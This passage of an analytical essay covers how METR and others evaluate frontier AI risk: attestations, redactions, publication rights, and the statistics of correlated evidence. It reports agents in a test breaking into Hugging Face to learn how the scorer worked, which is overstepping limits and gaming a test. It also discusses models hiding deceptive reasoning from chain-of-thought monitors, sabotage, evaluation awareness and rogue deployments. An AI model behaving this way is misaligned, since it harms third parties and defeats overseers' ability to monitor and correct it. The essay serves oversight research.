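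Several of the assertions describe only what OpenAI knew. A company that has never looked for contrary evidence can truthfully say it knows of none. A more useful attestation also describes how someone looked for such evidence. For example, in its later checklist for Anthropic, METR asked the company to confirm both that nobody had seen the model sandbag during training and that the company had run monitoring that should have detected sandbagging.

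### How one answer changed

METR wrote that checklist for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR ran no new tests to review this argument. It received the unredacted report, a draft critique by another team inside Anthropic, samples of data from behavioural tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 hadn't reached a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

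METR published the checklist's ten main assumptions but not Anthropic's answers, so readers can see METR's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI's answers, but not both questions and answers for either company. If each of the ten statements has a 95% chance of being right and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). An evaluator therefore needs to know which ones its conclusion depends on.

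Some of the assumptions concerned the chain of thought. METR wanted to know whether training had penalised the model for reasoning about deception, because a model trained this way might stop writing about deception without becoming more honest. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then flag less deception.

Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its risk report. It later published information about the pressure in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

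METR doesn't accuse Anthropic of trying to mislead anyone, and the people who gave the first answer may not have known. But the new answer affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that a model might learn not to mention bad goals without having to reason about it, especially under this kind of pressure. It still considered catastrophic sabotage very unlikely, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

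A follow-up question exposed the mistake, but only because Anthropic was willing to look again. METR couldn't search the training records itself. For the same reason, it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of *effective compute*, the amount of computation a model's training would have needed if algorithms had stayed the same. Anthropic explained how it had calculated the estimates, so METR could judge the method but not the inputs.

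METR also asked about monitoring and whistleblowing. Anthropic shared evidence on how accurate its monitors were. METR considered running the monitors on its own collection of misbehaviour, but decided with Anthropic's researchers that the behaviours didn't match well enough. On whistleblowing, Anthropic said it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy. This answer has the same weakness as a company's statement that it knows of no contrary evidence, because an employee might notice a problem and not report it.

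The most direct check was to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview can't establish much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an important answer is wrong, and that an employee would know this and mention it 30% of the time. After k interviews that reveal nothing, the chance that the answer is wrong is

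0.2 × 0.7ᵏ / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7ᵏ)

One interview lowers it from 20% to about 15%. Five lower it to 4%, if the five employees didn't all get their information from the same person or document. METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers. This takes almost no effort and could reach far more people than interviews, but it works only if an employee is willing to contradict the company.

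The review also improved Anthropic's report before it came out. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 and 3. One remaining significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take for some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning a later model's training data. That complexity depends on Anthropic's precautions, which outsiders can't observe.

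### Reviews in 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR says the version it received included five passages of non-public evidence. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It thought that evaluation awareness might have distorted Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, so there might be more still undiscovered. This objection didn't depend on Anthropic's word, because the missed misbehaviour was itself evidence that the tests were incomplete.

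METR was more confident in its conclusion because customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Someone judging the model before its release wouldn't have had that evidence. A few weeks without a major incident is also stronger evidence against frequent or obvious misbehaviour than against concealed sabotage.

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, from 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews. It recommends the first review, which covers the report as originally written. If an evaluator reviews only the corrected version, readers can't tell how good the company's reasoning was before somebody checked it.

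METR was much more critical in May, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR didn't think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small, the questions were poorly framed and the possible answers weren't detailed enough. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

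Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. This can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company surveys 20 randomly chosen employees and all of them say that a model can't do their job. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of all staff might disagree. If one of the 20 hadn't answered and would have said that it could, the upper limit would be about 22%. The employees may also be wrong. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster.

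METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR could check the conclusion without trusting the survey because Opus 4.6 was already in public use. If the model had existed only inside Anthropic, METR would have had no public experience to draw on, and a weak survey might have been most of its evidence.

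METR has continued to publish reviews of this kind, according to its list of publications. A review published on 20 October 2026 covers the section of Anthropic's August risk report about misalignment in high-stakes settings, and another published on 5 November covers the report's section on automated research.

Evaluators can sometimes replace an attestation with a test, which can reveal problems the developer doesn't know about. For example, a developer might say that its internal monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent. In a project published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In another, published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. Both projects found new vulnerabilities.

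### Four companies in one report

All these reviews began with one developer's report on its own models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead set its own question, which was whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR ran its own tests and combined the results with published research. It then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication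 and made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in early 2026, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

A report on a company, rather than a model, can cover systems that no customer uses. Evaluators can also build on it in later evaluations. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI updated its answers to some of the questions from the earlier exercise, so METR could see what the company said had changed.

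METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could leave without METR telling the public, as long as the company left before approving the use of its information. METR doesn't say that any company left, but the published report would look the same whether four companies had joined and stayed or five had joined and one had left. A company with a bad private report would have the most reason to leave, so readers can't assume that the four are typical of the industry.

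Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and says that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. It stands by its conclusions, but the absence of criticism of a particular company doesn't mean that METR found nothing to criticise.

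### Reconstructing an incident from transcripts

Sometimes the evidence that only a developer has is a record of a past event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August report on the incident examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

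Transcripts are better evidence than a company's summary because the investigator can check what each agent wrote and did. Once the investigator has decided what counts as taking part, it is fairly easy to count the agents that did, but harder to work out why they did it. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was a less important goal.

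To support a conclusion like this, an investigator has to find points in the transcripts where the two motives would lead to different behaviour. An agent seeking only the answers would probably stop once it had them, while one trying to understand the scorer might keep going or ignore answers it came across. The agents' stated reasons are also evidence, but models don't always write down the reasoning behind their actions, so the investigator should compare what the agents wrote with what they did.

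The developer also controls which transcripts the investigator gets. If some are missing, the rest may give a misleading picture of how the incident began or how many agents took part. In a case like this, the victim may have its own logs that can confirm part of what happened. In July, METR had published its views on such investigations, including the questions that an outside team should answer, the access it might need and how it should share the results.

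With so many messages, the method of searching them matters almost as much as the messages themselves. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. The prompts probably told AI models what to look for. If so, readers can't work out what those models would have missed.

### What companies remove, and why

*Redaction* is the removal of information from an evaluator's published report at the developer's demand. Companies also redact their own risk reports before publishing them. An evaluator who has seen both the full and redacted versions can tell the public roughly what is missing without revealing it.

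METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions to a report in October 2025. It looked at what kinds of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the removals struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked each redaction in place, so readers could be sure that the rest of the text was intact.

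Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic had removed the information it used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, as well as details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differ. METR agreed that the figures should stay private but asked for a summary. The final report therefore says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, and includes some details about Opus 4.1. Readers still can't check the estimate, but they can see what METR's agreement depends on.

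Anthropic said it redacted information that could help people misuse AI or that was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity causes more disputes with evaluators, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes this as a key sticking point in talks between evaluators and developers. For example, knowing the amount of computing power behind a new model helps an evaluator judge whether its abilities are likely to jump, but it also helps a competitor decide how much to spend.

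In November 2026, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a further reason for withholding such evidence in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

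This argument is serious for detailed techniques, which others could copy. It is less convincing for broad results, such as whether a particular part of the research process is slowing progress, though even these might show competitors where to invest. An outsider can't judge particular cases without seeing the redacted material. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, so an evaluator's opinion of each one is useful.

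Developers may also worry about what happens to information after they share it. In August 2026, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information in either case. An evaluator that holds private reports on four competing companies is an attractive target for attackers.

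### Evidence transparency

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for *evidence transparency*. She means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion, so that readers can form their own view instead of relying on the evaluator's judgement. They would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had judged every difficult scientific question correctly.

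Cotra's first reason is that companies need to learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so researchers rely on each other's papers and risk reports. These usually don't explain practical matters such as training or monitoring in enough detail for another company to repeat the work. She thinks the industry can't develop serious common standards without that detail.

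Cotra also wants scientists outside the companies to take part. They now know too little about what happens inside. They would bring fresh ideas and different incentives, since a catastrophe would harm them too but they have much less to gain than company employees from moving fast. She expects that standards written with their help would balance safety and speed differently.

Her last reason is that if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it did a thorough job, so a company could get away with choosing a friendly one. When METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, it gave specific reasons that another researcher could dispute, which made its criticism much easier to assess than a bare statement that the survey was poor.

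McCandlish's objection applies mainly to the first of these reasons, since anything that helps other companies learn could also help them build more powerful models. How serious this is depends on the subject. A detailed account of how a company checks its monitors would mostly help others with safety, although it might also reveal the monitors' weaknesses. An account of what speeds up AI research is close to the roadmap he wants to keep private. Full evidence transparency is therefore easier to achieve for monitoring or past incidents than for the pace of research.

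Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that METR doesn't have time to publish everything. She thinks that the Hugging Face report came fairly close to her standard, despite the missing prompts and code, and that a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as she can.

### Who controls publication

METR's right to publish has grown considerably. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR says nobody should call that work an audit.

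In October 2025, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication but changed nothing. METR had an informal understanding that the check was only for confidential information. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A communications team looks after a company's reputation, so requiring its approval is harder to justify on grounds of confidentiality than requiring a lawyer's. By June 2026, the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had agreed to a public report that they couldn't veto.

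The terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 go further, because METR can also dispute the redactions that the company may still require. According to Infobae, these redactions must fall into a few categories defined in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contain. Evaluators on the middle of Anthropic's three tiers can also challenge redactions publicly.

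CNA reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio still needs approval to publish, but according to CNA, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and broader publication rights after the review. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

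Anthropic says that evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Not all of its own arrangements with evaluators meet these conditions. SecureBio lacks the freedom to publish, and Accenture's business ties to Anthropic make it hard to call Accenture financially independent. METR comes closest to meeting all four.

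Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Like METR, these examiners see confidential information every day and learn how the institution really operates. But a bank can't choose its regulator, while Anthropic chose METR. CNA reports that experts see this power to choose, which OpenAI also has, as a threat to evaluators' independence.

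The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed its own terms for developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes that METR analyse three things with a developer's help: the developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment; whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. The first analysis would address the problem behind Anthropic's mistaken answer in 2025, because METR would examine the effects of training instead of just asking about them.

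UA.News reports that OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to METR's at Anthropic. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. MercoPress describes the agreement as voluntary. OpenAI's promise is voluntary too, and its value will depend on details such as who can approve publication and whether staff can speak to evaluators in private.

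Some people at OpenAI have already spoken publicly. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches and resigned in the autumn of 2026. He agreed with other recently departed staff that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". The post also mentions that OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers. The dismissals alone don't show whether employees can safely contradict the company in an interview, because that depends on why OpenAI fired the researchers.

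### Funding

METR gets its money from donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

Donations protect METR from a company that threatens to stop paying, but they can't replace a company's cooperation. METR took no payment from any of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, but it still allowed silent exits and omitted criticisms as concessions. It needed the companies' models, their answers and their permission to use what they had told it, and any of them could have refused.

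## When do several pieces of evidence count as independent?

Several pieces of evidence strengthen a conclusion more when one mistake could not easily have produced them all. METR seldom relies on one kind of evidence. It may have a test score, a search of the model's reasoning, written answers from the developer and an interview with an employee. If all four suggest that a model is safe, the conclusion looks much stronger than it would with only one. But if the developer handed over the wrong version of the model, the score and the search both describe a model that nobody will use, and the employee may not know about the mix-up.

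### Triangulation

In social science, *triangulation* means testing one conclusion with several methods whose likely errors differ. The term comes from surveying, where sighting a distant tower from one spot gives only its direction, and a second sighting from somewhere else fixes its position.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) advised psychologists to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the results. Suppose a researcher measures honesty and sociability, each with a questionnaire and by asking people's friends. The two measures of honesty should agree. The two questionnaires should agree much less, because they concern different traits. If the questionnaires agree closely, the researcher is probably measuring how people fill in questionnaires. Evaluators can run the same check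 on AI models. If a multiple-choice test of honesty ranks models in almost the same order as a multiple-choice test of chemistry, the honesty test may be measuring skill at multiple-choice tests.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result *robust* if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. He also described how researchers can wrongly conclude that a result is robust. For example, several mathematical models in biology had agreed that natural selection between groups of animals was too weak to matter much. A later review found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made selection between groups look weak, so their agreement was mostly a product of those assumptions.

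Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016) set a stricter requirement in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, a paper about finding the causes of disease. The methods must address the same question, and their main sources of bias must be different and unrelated. Researchers should also state which way each bias would probably push the result. Biases that push in opposite directions are the most useful. If one method tends to overstate a drug's benefit and another tends to understate it, and the drug appears to work under both, neither bias can explain the agreement.

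### Three tests with one blind spot

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous property. The evaluator has a test that misses the property 20% of the time and never gives a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, one pass leaves

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If the evaluator has three such tests and they miss independently, a dangerous model has a 0.8% chance of passing all three (0.2³). A model that passes all three then has a 0.09% chance of being dangerous.

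Now suppose half of those misses have a single cause. There is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would pass every test of this kind, perhaps because it recognises them all. In the remaining cases each test misses independently, about 11% of the time, so the miss rate of each test is still 20% overall. The chance that a dangerous model passes k tests is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but the 0.1 stays.

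| Tests passed | Chance of danger, independent misses | Chance of danger, half the misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.000001% | 1.1% |

The right-hand column never falls below about 1.1%, however many tests are added. An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence understates the risk by a factor of about 12 after three passes and about a million after ten.

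To find out whether the three tests share a failure, the evaluator has to run them all on the same models, including some known to be dangerous, and count how often they all miss the same one. Checking each test separately wouldn't reveal a shared failure, because each catches 80% of dangerous models either way. Independent tests would all miss a given dangerous model 0.8% of the time, while tests with the shared failure would all miss it about 10% of the time. Evaluators could measure this rate in auditing games, at least for planted faults.

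After three passes, a fourth test that avoids the shared failure is much more useful than another test of the same kind. If it also misses 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 1.1% to 0.2%. Even if it missed the property half the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 0.6%, which is lower than a thousand more passes on the old kind of test could bring it.

The calculation depends on the 10% chance of a shared failure. If that chance were 1%, the floor would be about 0.1%. Usually nobody has measured it, so the evaluator has to estimate it by judgement and should tell readers the estimate.

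### When repeating a test beats varying it

Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this question. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) describe the *variety-of-evidence thesis* as the claim that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence does. But Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* that the thesis sometimes fails.

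In their model an instrument is either reliable or useless, and nobody knows which. A useless instrument gives a positive result with some fixed probability, a, whatever the truth is. Let r be the chance that the instrument is reliable. In the simplest version, a reliable instrument is always right. Two positive results from one instrument then confirm the hypothesis more than one positive result from each of two instruments if

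(1 − a) × (1 − r) > ½

This requires both that the instrument is probably useless and that a useless instrument seldom gives a positive result.

Two passes from one safety test can be stronger evidence than one pass from each of two tests. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of being reliable, a useless test passes a model only 10% of the time, and the model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Two passes from the same test reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to 0.9%, while one pass from each of two tests reduces it to 2.4%. A useless test would pass a model twice only 1% of the time, so the second pass is good evidence that the test is reliable, and if it is reliable, the model is safe. With two separate tests, only one pass supports the reliability of each.

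When a model passes a safety test, repeating that test will rarely give stronger evidence than running a different one. A broken safety test usually passes nearly everything, so a is close to 1, the left-hand side is close to zero, and the different test gives stronger evidence. If a useless test always passes the model, repeating it adds nothing. Repetition is more likely to be the better choice with alarms, because if a detector that seldom goes off without reason goes off twice, that is some evidence that it works.

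The first reply to Bovens and Hartmann, Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), treated unreliable sources as systematically biased instead of random, which is closer to the case of a model that recognises every test. Under this assumption, Claveau found that fully independent sources do confirm a hypothesis more strongly than fully dependent ones. However, most real sources are partly independent, and Claveau found that making these more independent doesn't always increase confirmation.

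Later papers have changed the conditions under which the thesis fails, but exceptions remain. Claveau and Grenier explain that in the 2013 model the thesis fails only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable. Their paper *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* shows that it can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* models instruments more realistically, with reliable ones that make random errors and biased ones that aren't perfectly consistent. The thesis still fails, but over a considerably smaller range.

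The same paper objects that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long series of identical results from one instrument never looks too good to be true, though in practice it should. If an AI system behaves perfectly in thousands of scenarios designed to elicit bad behaviour, an evaluator has reason to wonder whether it recognised them as tests.

### Arguments with two legs

Engineers have studied this question because they have to decide whether software is safe enough for uses such as shutting down a nuclear reactor. They often build a case with two "legs", such as a long run of tests without a failure and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood connect this approach to an older practice called design diversity, in which separate teams each build the same program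 in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, quantified how much a second leg reduces doubt about a claim. They modelled a two-legged argument as a network of linked probabilities, including the chance that each leg's assumptions are wrong. In an example they considered reasonably plausible, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. That reduction is useful, but far smaller than multiplying the two legs' doubts together would suggest. If each leg alone left 5% doubt, multiplying would give 0.25%, a twentieth of the doubt left by one leg.

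They also found that adding a second leg that fully supports the claim can leave less confidence than the first leg gave alone. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and both legs use the same written definition of a dangerous answer. There is a 5% chance that the definition is so loose that every model passes. If the definition is sound, the first leg passes every safe model and one in ten unsafe models. When the model passes the first leg, the chance that it is unsafe falls to 1.6%.

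If the definition is sound, the second leg passes only one safe model in ten and no unsafe ones. The model passes again, and the chance that it is unsafe *rises* to 3.7%. A pass was so unlikely under a sound definition that the probability that the definition is loose goes from about 5% to 37%, and if it is loose, the first pass was no evidence of safety either.

Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. The possibility still gives evaluators a reason to be suspicious when a model does unexpectedly well on a test that good models normally fail, especially if an earlier result relied on the same definition or software.

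### What AI evaluations have in common

Evaluators of AI systems have at least four common causes of error to worry about.

| Shared failure | What it could distort | Evidence that might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| One developer supplies all the access | Tests on the wrong version; interviews and documents that leave out the same facts | Ordinary customer accounts after release; records held by a victim of an incident |
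| The model recognises tests | Every test of behaviour that it recognises | Monitoring of real use |
| Evaluators use the same test software | Every score from that software, in the same direction | A second harness; reading transcripts by hand |
| Similar AI models mark the answers | Every result that depends on those marks | People marking a random sample |

Using several evaluators doesn't remove the limitations they share. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, both had very little time to test early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and both worried that the model recognised their scenarios. Clean results from both would have been much weaker evidence than two independent clean results.

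A software problem that affects several scores can be hard to notice. GPT-6 Astra's six scores in ARC Prize's Standard harness all understated what the model could do, because the harness dropped its earlier reasoning. Someone who saw only those scores might have taken them as six separate pieces of evidence about the model's limit. An error like this is especially worrying in a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring.

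### AI models as graders

Evaluators often have thousands of answers to mark, so they use AI models as judges, and some use several judges to catch each other's mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote will miss only 2.8%. If they all miss the same answers, the vote will miss 10%, the same as a single judge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. It covers more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

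Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. But Kim and colleagues found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed, so using models from several companies may not give an evaluator independent judges. Wrong answer keys could account for some of the correlation among the best models, which make few real mistakes. If two models both give the right answer to a question whose key is wrong, the leaderboard records a shared mistake. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain the similar errors in judging CVs, however.

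Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. κ would be 0 for models whose mistakes were unrelated and 1 for identical models. The full version of κ also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

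Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how good those models were. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. If this continues, using one leading model to check another will provide less independent evidence each year, even as the individual judges improve.

A standard formula in statistics shows what correlation does to a panel of judges. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then averaging n of them is worth as much as averaging

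n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no panel of any size is worth more than two. The formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer. If all the judges are too lenient about one kind of answer, adding judges won't reduce that error at all. It is usually better to spend some of the money on having people mark a random sample, though they need a definition of harm that they can apply consistently.

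### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR faced these problems when it studied whether AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. It published the result on 5 November 2026. If AI makes AI research much faster, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

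Four kinds of evidence are visible in the public version.

| Evidence | What METR found | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index | Scores growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Mostly measures tasks with checkable answers; the earlier period may have been unusually slow |
| Computing records | Faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration | Rule out one explanation but don't measure the speed |
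| About 15 interviews | Staff report dramatic help from AI, mainly as an assistant | People may overestimate the help; some topics were off limits |
| Informal staff polls | Staff using the best internal model feel about 12 times as productive | Self-reported and hard to convert into research progress |

The index, AECI, is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It is the only one of the four that directly measures how fast the models are improving, but its result depends on choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

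The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, using only the largest type of model available at each time. The data also fitted a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Dprkay thought METR's analysis ruled out a jump with no change in slope. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump may not happen again, while a steeper slope might continue.

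Outsiders can partly check the index by testing released models. thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for its latest Haiku model had already put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. He also accepts that someone looking only at public models could see the Mythos jump and no other change. The case for a continuing acceleration therefore depends considerably on models that only Anthropic could score.

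### Do the other sources confirm the index?

The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling, as METR says, but they would also be consistent with many other answers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure of 12 came from polls on the company's Slack and from interviews, and that it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

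Nobody claims that the models are improving 12 times as fast. Part of the progress depends on how quickly staff work, and the rest depends on things such as waiting for experiments to finish. If a share f of the time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / 12)

This gives 1.4 if f is 30%, 2 if it is 55%, and 3.75 if it is 80%. The polls fit a doubling only if f is near 55%, and we can't infer f from the polls.

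People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, the median respondent said AI tools made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had tentative reasons to doubt even these lower estimates. The polls at Anthropic are therefore much better evidence that AI is helping, and helping more than it used to, than of how much it helps.

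The interviews and the polls should not count as two separate confirmations, because they draw on the same workforce. People who work at an AI company may share an inflated idea of how much its models help them, and they may have seen the company's own estimates before METR asked them.

A company can improve its models faster by increasing its training compute more quickly than before, and the index alone can't distinguish that from faster research. The computing records let METR confidently rule out this explanation. They don't show that AI was the cause, because Anthropic might also have hired better researchers or had a run of good ideas. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

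If METR had instead obtained three independent measurements of the acceleration, each with a range of 1.3 to 3, averaging them on a logarithmic scale would have narrowed the range to roughly 1.6 to 2.5. METR kept the wide range, which seems right for evidence of this kind.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text, includes METR's own list of possible errors. The estimate could be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on checkable tasks, or to reasons why Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. It could be too low if some growth rates have recently risen further, or if the index understates the effect of the models in real use. Stating the likely direction of each error is what Lawlor and colleagues recommend. It is reassuring that they don't all point the same way, though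 METR can't show that they cancel out.

### One company behind every source

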